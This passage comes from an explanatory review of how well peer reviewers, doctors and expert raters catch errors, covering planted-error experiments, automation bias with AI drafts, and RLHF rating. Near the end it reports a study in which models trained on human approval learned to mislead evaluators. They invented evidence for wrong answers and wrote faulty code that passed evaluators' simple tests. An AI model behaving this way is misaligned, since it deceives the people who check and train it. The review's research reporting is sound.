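| Before review | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| After one expert | 60 | 280 | 82% |
| After two experts | 6 | 196 | 97% |

The experts remove about 80% of the errors, but almost all the errors that remain are plausible, so someone who reads the approved text will be more likely to miss each one.

The same effect can make the second expert look less competent. The first expert catches 66% of the errors in the manuscripts, while the second catches only 41% of those that remain, although the two are equally good at finding each type. An expert's detection rate on rough drafts is therefore a poor predictor of their rate on text that someone else has already checked.

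The example also assumes that the two experts miss errors independently, but people with similar training may find the same false statements plausible. If one specialist misses an error such as "Banting and Best", a second may miss it too, and the second review would then remove fewer errors than the table suggests. A reviewer with a different background might catch more of them.

Researchers usually plant plausible errors, so their test passages resemble checked text more than a rough draft. The graduate students failed to catch about a third of the errors in their own fields, but they would probably miss a smaller share in a draft full of obvious mistakes. The one-third figure may be a better estimate of what they would miss in text that another expert has already corrected.

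Looking up claims can help with plausible errors, as long as readers don't look up only what they already doubt. Donovan (2020), in *You Could Look it up*, found that people repeated fewer errors from stories when they could search online while answering later questions. A reviewer who checks every important claim against a source may catch a plausible error without suspecting it first.

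## Peer reviewers reading papers with inserted mistakes

Before publishing a paper, a journal's editors usually send the manuscript to a few specialists, called peer reviewers, who look for faults and advise on whether to accept it. Unlike someone reading a story about a planetarium, a peer reviewer expects to find something wrong. Reviewers also take their time, averaging nearly two hours per manuscript in a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

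Researchers have tested peer reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. Most of these errors are faults of method or reporting, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments in a clinical trial. To catch one, a reviewer has to work out from the description what the researchers did and recognise why it matters, whereas a false statement in a laboratory story, such as "Saturn is the largest planet", contradicts a fact that a reader can recall. The experiments measured only whether reviewers detected the errors, not whether they later repeated or believed them.

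### Two or three errors out of eight or nine

In an early experiment reported in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on a median of two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

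Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group did not know that the paper was part of a study and performed about as well as the others, which is some evidence that reviewers in such experiments behave much as they normally do.

In a later, larger experiment, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 609 BMJ reviewers and sent them up to three papers each over about a year. Each paper described a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work and contained nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had inserted. The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study.

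In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. That is 29% to 33%, close to the share of errors that people catch when they check stories sentence by sentence, but the tasks are so different that the match is probably a coincidence. Reviewers also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review.

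In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation most often. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. One possible reason is that people who assess randomised trials learn to check the randomisation every time, even when nothing in the paper seems odd. To notice other faults, they may first have to become suspicious, which is the step that fails when readers accept Moses in place of Noah.

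For the BMJ papers, Schroter and colleagues chose trials about medical records and communication because these subjects apply to all areas of health care. The reviewers were therefore experts in medicine and, to varying degrees, in research methods, but not necessarily in the topic. A cardiologist might find more errors in a trial of a heart drug.

### Reviewers who stop once they have enough

A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may see no reason to list the rest. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described doing this in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had unknowingly taken part in a BMJ experiment that inserted eight errors into a paper. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, had just cited the experiment as evidence against peer review. Greenhalgh had named three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable,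 and offered a fuller list, but they never asked for it. She was sure that many other reviewers had done the same.

Smith replied that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. He also said that some of the inserted errors concerned interpretation. This matters for the count too, because a reviewer could read such a passage carefully and disagree that it was an error.

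The 2008 results suggest that stopping early was not the main reason reviewers listed so few errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had not found enough to condemn the paper, so they had reason to keep looking, but they listed fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it.

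On the first paper, these less critical reviewers, who did not recommend rejection, made up 30% of those who went on to complete another review and 42% of those who dropped out. Stopping early cannot explain why they let the paper through, but it may have lowered the error counts of reviewers who rejected it. The true detection rate is therefore probably somewhat above 30%, by an unknown amount.

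Reviewers can also correctly reject a paper without finding most of its errors. Among those who had received no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they reported only 2.13 of its nine major errors on average. One serious flaw is enough to reject a manuscript, but a reader who is correcting a text leaves in every error they miss.

### Contradictions in a published trial

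Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided the problems of early stopping and disputed errors. They asked 260 people to search the tables and figures of one published paper for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. The paper, on stem-cell treatment for heart failure, already contained 39 discrepancies, so none had to be inserted.

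Reviewers could catch some of the inserted mistakes with arithmetic alone. The control group had 200 patients, so any percentage of it had to be a multiple of 0.5, but the paper reported 18.1%. Another table gave a change of −29.3 for a measurement that went from 1546 to 1539. Elsewhere, check-ups were recorded for patients who had already died or dropped out.

Participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of participants found none. The best reader found 26. Overall, 82% of participants missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy, and nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient had an impossible negative score on a heart-failure severity scale.

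Half the participants were medical students and only 23 were consultants or professors, so the overall figure is weak evidence about senior experts. But the median participant who was not a medical student also found none of the mistakes. Participants with more publications found slightly more mistakes (a correlation of 0.13), as did those who spent longer on the task (0.22). Those who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the mistakes.

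Many participants probably never compared the numbers. Lack of knowledge cannot explain results like these, since almost everyone in the sample could subtract one number from another. Afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's main tables. Others said they had been looking for conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients, which is how doctors normally read a trial. Participants also spent a median of 20 minutes, much less than the BMJ reviewers.

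Cole and colleagues had studied the paper at length before the experiment and knew of 37 discrepancies, but their participants found two more. Additional readers help, but when some errors are much harder to find than others, they help less than the average detection rate suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding any given error. Together they would find 66% of the errors. If the paper instead has three easy errors, which each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding, and six hard ones, with a 10% chance each, the average reviewer still finds 30%, but the three together find only about half.

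### What training added

The 2004 trial mainly tested whether training improves reviews. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another received a self-study package by post. Both covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The rest received no training. The second paper arrived two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

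| Training | Major errors found, second paper (of 9) | Major errors found, third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine major errors than untrained reviewers did (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37 for the self-study package and 0.47 to 1.19 for the workshop). By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance.

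The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more than the trained reviewers, whose averages also rose slightly. It is therefore not evidence that the trained reviewers forgot what they had learned. The untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the third paper may have been easier for them. Even the best group reported only 37% of the major errors. The effect of training on verdicts lasted longer, at least for the self-study group: 91% of them recommended rejecting the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained reviewers.

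Later summaries are consistent with a small benefit from training. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on editors' ratings of the reports, though the estimate was imprecise. These conclusions are compatible because the ratings also cover qualities such as how constructive the comments are, so a reviewer can find one more error without writing a noticeably better report.

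If reviewers missed errors mainly because they had never learned the principles, a day of instruction should have helped more than this. But a day may be too short to teach the principles properly. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers knew them, so we don't know how many of the missed errors reviewers would have recognised if someone had pointed to the right sentence.

### Age, rank and experience

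Most evidence on seniority comes from editors' ratings of reviews and not from counts of planted errors. At the same Peer Review Congress, van Rooyen and colleagues presented an analysis of 286 pairs of reviews. Ratings fell by a full standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 50 and then levelled off. Training in epidemiology or statistics raised them by a quarter of a standard deviation. Academic position and the number of papers a person refereed each year had no detectable effect. (In their written conclusion, van Rooyen and colleagues credit older reviewers with better reviews, which contradicts their own results and is presumably a slip.)

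Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 experienced reviewers at a specialty journal, whose editors rated 2,856 of their reviews over four years. Most of the reviewer characteristics studied, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict the ratings. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, puts the finding more strongly, saying that no identifiable type of training or experience predicted performance.

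Everyone in these samples was already qualified, so the studies show only that, among qualified people, a more senior title is a poor guide to who will write the better review. They do not show that expertise is useless for reviewing. The lower ratings of older reviewers are also consistent with older adults' resistance to errors in stories. A fifty-year-old professor may know more than a junior colleague and still write a shorter, less careful report because of other demands on their time.

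### AI systems searching for errors in papers

AI systems now find a larger share of planted errors in papers than the BMJ's reviewers did, although the papers and the errors were different. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The systems missed different errors, so together they caught 93.

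AI reviewers differ widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on 357 errors inserted into astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. Two freely available models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all the errors, even in their own field.

These figures are hard to compare with the human ones for reasons besides the choice of papers. An AI system can easily list every fault it finds, whereas a busy professor may stop at three. Litvak also did not measure false alarms.

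*To Err Is Human* (2025) does provide such a measure. Its AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 inserted mistakes. The published papers contained more than four confirmed mistakes each on average, although the researchers classed only 86 of the 263 as more substantive.

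For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. In some comments, the scientists credited AI reviewers with catching the kind of contradiction that Cole's participants missed. One paper gave numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value, and an AI reviewer pointed it out. In another, a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each caught a different factual mistake. Individual comments like these cannot show which kind of reviewer catches more mistakes.

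The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers and editors seem to give omissions a lot of attention. Purcell and Davidoff, also at the 1997 congress, traced 206 changes to seven articles between submission and publication in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Missing information accounted for 46% of the changes and inaccuracies for only 7%. The manuscripts may have contained few inaccuracies to begin with, or the reviewers and editors may have been better at noticing missing information than false statements.

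## Doctors working with AI output that contained errors

Doctors who check AI-written messages and notes find most of them acceptable, whereas peer reviewers expect a manuscript to contain faults. The doctors then sign or send the text under their own names, and hospitals rely on their check to keep errors out of patients' records. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that this check works only if doctors can spot the errors and actually review the text, and that studies of AI note-taking have mostly measured time saved and workload instead.

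A doctor may accept an error in AI output because they don't know the relevant fact. They may also know the fact but fail to notice that the output contradicts it, which is the knowledge neglect behind the Moses illusion. Or they may notice the contradiction and decide that the machine is probably right. The usual explanation for accepting an error is automation bias, which means following a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. This covers the last case, and also inattention if the doctor reads less carefully because a machine is usually reliable.

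Testing the same doctors without AI shows whether they could have reached the right answer themselves. It is harder to tell whether they noticed the error, because doctors send the same message whether they overlook a mistake or notice it but defer to the AI.

### Replies to patients with four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors from 13 clinics each worked through 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up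 of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, can begin with vomiting and stomach pain.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited the draft but left the error in. Editing a draft was therefore not proof of careful checking.

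Doctors probably missed the four errors for different reasons. Primary care doctors know how to spell common drug names, so those who didn't correct the misspelling most likely didn't notice it. Vaccination guidance changes often, and some doctors may not have known the current version. Only five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis error. They all learn about ketoacidosis in training, but recognising it in a parent's message is harder than recalling what it is. The draft may have made this harder by suggesting a stomach virus. Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors may fail to see other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible.

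All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment measured how often errors got through, not how many of them the AI caused doctors to miss. Measuring that would require some doctors to answer the same messages without a draft. Doctors also miss errors when they proofread without AI suggestions. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes two studies of radiology reports. Senior radiologists detected 89% of errors in one, and human readers detected between 33% and 69% in the other.

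In a survey after the experiment, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues think the sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, it happened quickly, since more than one draft in five contained a serious error. Doctors would have even less reason to stay alert in a clinic where errors are rarer.

### A trial of right and wrong diagnostic advice

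*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. Half the doctors received the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

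Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

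These averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect performance on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice the average, or 28 points on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. Under the same assumption, the doctors still ranked the correct diagnosis first in roughly 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Many of them either rejected the advice or never looked at it.

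Doctors were randomly assigned to receive the faulty advice, so differences in medical knowledge are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. The trial cannot show whether the misled doctors missed a conflict between the advice and what they knew, or noticed it and deferred to the advice anyway. It also doesn't rule out that lack of knowledge played a part, since a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis has good reason to rely on advice.

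The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the gap may combine harm from bad advice with help from good advice. As a hypothetical example, if doctors working alone would rank the right diagnosis first 80% of the time, then sound advice raised this by about 10 points and faulty advice lowered it by about four. Most of the gap would then come from the help that good advice gave.

The AI course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. But every doctor in the trial took it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. With 22 doctors in each group, the trial was also too small to compare junior and senior doctors reliably.

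### Mammograms read with and without AI

Some of the best evidence on automation bias comes from radiologists who read mammograms, because they give a definite verdict on each image. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on how AI suggestions affected inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

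As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment did not compare these readings with readings made without AI. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong suggestion might therefore have made the same mistake without it. Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that automation bias might be reduced by showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

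Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham made the missing comparison in a small study published in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked. The table gives the readers' results for these two groups of cases.

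| Error by the AI tool | Readers' correct verdicts without AI | Readers' correct verdicts with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Marked a normal mammogram | 21% | 39% |

The readers had found most of the missed cancers six weeks earlier, so a lack of skill can't explain the fall from 71% to 39%. Long experience did not prevent it either. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract from the same team (Taib, Partridge and colleagues), gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

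The second row is more surprising, because the readers did better on normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the marks scored only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who saw something suspicious fell from six without AI to two with it. But in both rows, readers called fewer cases suspicious in the second round. If they had become more reluctant to call any case suspicious, that would account for part of the fall in the first row. Their results on cancers that the tool correctly marked would help to separate this reluctance from the effect of the tool not marking a cancer.

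Eye-tracking suggests that when the tool had missed a cancer, readers examined the images almost as closely as they did without AI but judged them differently. Their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, and stayed on each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These drops of about 4% to 6% are much smaller than the drop in detections, which fell by nearly half. However, the averages do not show whether readers' eyes rested on the cancer itself, so some may have overlooked it by looking just as closely in the wrong places.

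A study from Milan comes closer to measuring deference. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that the study gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI recommendations to see how often they changed their decisions, and that they followed the wrong advice in about a third of cases. Any radiologist who abandoned a correct decision had already used the knowledge needed to reach it.

### Clinical experience and the order of advice

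More experienced doctors resisted wrong AI advice better in a study of skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's university department, Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. For the public, these explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students also tended to defer to wrong advice, but primary care doctors' accuracy held steady.

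Xu suggests that experts can check an AI's explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, and fits the finding that biology and history graduate students caught more errors in their own fields. But accuracy can also hold steady because a doctor who would have misdiagnosed a patient anyway has no correct diagnosis to abandon after seeing the AI's answer. This may apply here, since primary care doctors are not skin specialists. The students and doctors also differed in age and medical knowledge as well as in years of practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

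The doctors were also more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view, especially when it came with an explanation. Committing to a diagnosis first may make doctors retrieve what they know, much as judging a statement's truth at first reading protected students from the effect of later repetition.

These doctors may have done well, while the mammogram readers did badly, partly because of when they received the advice, although the tasks differ in many other ways. A hospital can set up a diagnostic tool to show its answer only after the doctor has recorded their own. This is harder with a drafted reply or note, because a draft is meant to save the doctor from writing one.

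### Notes and discharge summaries for real patients

The experiments described so far used test cases. In October 2026, researchers reported a randomised trial of AI-drafted discharge documents for children leaving an emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results for 117 children, 58 of whom had documents drafted by a language model. The errors in these drafts were the model's own, and the researchers compared them with what remained after a doctor had edited and signed each document.

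| Mistake in the AI draft | Number in drafts | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong term | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The difference is too large to attribute to chance, although the numbers are small and several mistakes may have come from the same draft. It also fits the research on partial match. A statement with no support in the record describes something the doctor doesn't remember from the visit, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the right term should be and may belong to the same area of medicine. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate (this example is not from the trial). A doctor who knows which meaning is correct may misread the wrong term as the right one.

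Emergency doctors use such abbreviations every day, so they probably knew what these stood for. Some may have noticed a wrong expansion and thought it too trivial to fix. The researchers found no discrepancy in the final medical records that could have had serious consequences. Comparing drafts with signed documents cannot show whether a doctor overlooked a mistake or chose to leave it.

Many doctors now also use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a 2024 pilot in which 31 doctors used one for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. According to the review *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, 18% of those drafts left something out, 11.5% contained an invented statement, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected.

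The doctors in the pilot assessed the notes themselves, so these figures include only errors they noticed when asked to look. The true rates are probably higher. Taylor and colleagues (2026), who ran the pilot, found that the average share of AI-written words each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and that 15% of notes were not edited at all. Some unedited notes will have been correct, and some heavy edits may have reflected a doctor's taste in wording, so the editing figures are weak evidence of who was checking carefully.

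*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that looked for errors without relying on the doctors who used the notes. Three commercial scribes processed the same 142 consultations, and 31.3% of the resulting 565 notes had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. For some telephone consultations, two of the three products recorded a physical examination, which is impossible by telephone. A doctor needs no special knowledge to reject such a note, but has to stop and think about how the consultation took place.

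### Information missing from the draft

Published audits find that most errors in scribes' notes are omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries of patients' records, concludes that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, explains that a reader has to notice that something is absent without any words on the page to prompt them.

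Biro's experiment is a partial exception, since Fox and colleagues report that its doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is weak evidence because the experiment used only four errors. The task was also easier than checking a scribe's note in one respect, because the doctors could compare each drafted reply with the patient's message. To notice that a scribe has left out an allergy, a doctor must remember the conversation, perhaps several patients later. Medical knowledge helps only indirectly, by helping the doctor recognize that this kind of note should mention allergies.

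AI checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether language models rated a flawed note lower than an otherwise identical note without the flaw. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. Doctors could work from a similar list, but making and checking it would take some of the time the scribe was meant to save.

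### Time pressure and simulated stakes

One objection to the simulations is that a bad reply harms nobody, so doctors may treat the task as an exercise. They also lack the patient's history and cannot ask a colleague. Evidence from real clinics gives this objection some support. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of the ones they used, whereas Biro's doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged.

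Human review of real notes can also remove many errors. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. But those errors may have been easier to see, because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while a language model's mistakes usually read well. Edits to a note are also weak evidence that the doctor noticed its errors. In the emergency department trial, doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left most of the wrong expansions in place.

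Payment made Speckmann and Unkelbach's students more careful but not much better at finding errors, and higher stakes might affect doctors in the same way. The comparison is limited because doctors have stronger reasons to be careful than students playing for €12.

Time pressure could bias the results in either direction. Qazi's participants were hardly rushed, with an average of more than 12 minutes per case. Doctors at work face interruptions and a full inbox, and Biro and colleagues suspect that some are so overextended that they welcome any technology that promises relief. Checking also takes up time that AI is meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafted replies can leave doctors with more editing to do. Doctors who want to save time may therefore have to trust some claims without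 checking them.

The simulations probably exaggerate how often doctors encounter serious errors. The advice was wrong in half the cases in Qazi's faulty-advice group, and the mammography tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. These results cannot be used to predict how many patients would be harmed. But they may understate how likely a doctor is to miss any one error, because people who encounter an error every few minutes have more reason to be suspicious than people who encounter one a week.

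The absence of serious errors in the emergency department's final records is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Notes that doctors write themselves also contain errors. When Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. Their standard was stricter than ordinary practice, since a good short note leaves some things out, but the result shows that AI drafts should not be judged against a perfect record.

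### Whether doctors absorb the errors they miss

These studies measured what doctors did with a draft or a suggestion but didn't test what they believed later. A doctor who sent the outdated vaccination advice may have soon forgotten it, or may have repeated it to the next patient. The experiments on stories suggest that both happen, and that people are less likely to learn errors about facts they use often. Doctors' knowledge of drug names and common diagnoses should therefore be fairly safe, but their knowledge of recently changed guidance may not be.

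Raka and colleagues worry most about trainees, who may unknowingly adopt an AI system's errors. They found no study measuring whether trainees catch the errors in AI-written notes or whether they learn from them. They propose testing this in simulated consultations with planted errors, asking trainees to rate how thoroughly they checked each note, and comparing those ratings with the trainees' results.

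Errors about a particular patient pose a different risk. A doctor cannot use medical training to work out whether a patient had an examination in March, and has to rely on memory or the record. If the record contains an invented examination, the doctor who signed it may read it months later as a reminder of something that happened. The doctor would be in much the same position as the eyewitnesses who read an altered account of what they had seen.

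## Expert raters judging the accuracy of AI answers

Developers use expert ratings both to train AI models and to test them. An expert rater who approves a faulty answer can therefore affect the answers many people later get from a model, whereas a doctor who signs a faulty draft affects one patient's record.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to maximize the reward model's scores for its answers. The reward therefore reflects what raters approved, whether or not it was true. If a rater approves a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug, training makes similar answers more likely. One rater's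 mistake has little effect among thousands of ratings, but an error that most raters miss gets about the same reward as a correct answer.

Developers also test models against answer keys and marking schemes that experts wrote, so a mistake in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

A rater who misses an error may score one false answer as good. The rater may also come to believe the error, then approve other answers that repeat it and mark down those that contradict it. This is potentially worse, because one missed error can spoil many ratings. Checking answers against memory, however carefully, would not correct the false belief.

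The number of false answers raters see depends partly on how often models guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a knowledge test that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. Scores run from -100 to 100, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers give a score of 0. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure can therefore score lower than one that knows less but declines more often.

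### Whether raters come to believe the errors

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who rate AI answers come to believe the false ones and then misjudge later answers. The closest evidence is about content moderators, who review online posts for technology companies.

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 moderators, most of them in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated their interest in 16 COVID-19 headlines, half of them false, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some rated accuracy instead of interest at first reading. Repetition made false headlines more believable only for those who had rated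 interest.

Expert raters who check accuracy are more like the moderators who rated accuracy first, so they may share those moderators' protection against repeated errors. Brashier's experiments on students found similar protection. But the moderators gave all their ratings in one session, and the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues suggests that the protection fades after about two days. A rater may work on a project for weeks and see the same mistake in many answers. In some tasks, raters only choose which of two answers is better overall, and they can base that choice on tone or completeness without judging whether each claim is true.

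In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people became more accurate after following a debate between AI systems, while a single AI adviser made them more confident but no more accurate. The benefit of debate appeared to carry over to later judgements on related subtopics. If correct beliefs carry over, false ones may too, though the study does not establish this.

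Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether expert raters learn errors from the answers they judge. They would give raters answers with planted errors and, a week later, new answers to the same questions. Some of these new answers would repeat the errors. Raters who had not seen the first set would judge the new answers as a baseline.

### Assertive wording and training on approval

The evidence that raters score false answers as good is much stronger, and some of it concerns tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had AI models answer the same requests under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers compared these marks with their own careful check of 300 examples. The crowdworkers marked too few factual errors, most of all in the assertive answers.

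Overall quality scores had a similar bias. More assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because better answers sounded more assertive. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals to answer did. Training a model on such scores would therefore reward guessing more than saying "I don't know."

The crowdworkers had no special training in the subjects, and the "experts" they were compared with were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. It is therefore still uncertain how much an assertive tone sways specialists. A cardiologist who remembers the right dose has no reason to trust a wrong dose just because it is stated confidently, but one who relies on a quick impression may be swayed like anyone else.

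Wen and colleagues tested the effects of training models on approval. One small model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote computer programs. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to evaluate each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to evaluate each program.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy but made their wrong answers more convincing. On the reading questions, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. When Wen and colleagues used a reward model based on general user preferences, the share rose from 47% to 70%. Approval of faulty programs rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use.

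Three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words closely, so specialists with more time should do better. The models were also far weaker than current ones. Even so, better raters would only reduce the problem the experiment found, because training reinforces whatever errors they miss. Raters who caught most of a model's errors before training may therefore catch a smaller share afterwards. Expert review of manuscripts has a similar effect when it removes the obvious errors and leaves the plausible ones.

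### How often physicians agree

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, shows how much qualified raters agree. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers, such as advising emergency care when symptoms require it, and an AI model judges whether each answer meets them. To check the AI grader, OpenAI also had physicians make the same judgements.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion and usually judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Overall, they marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

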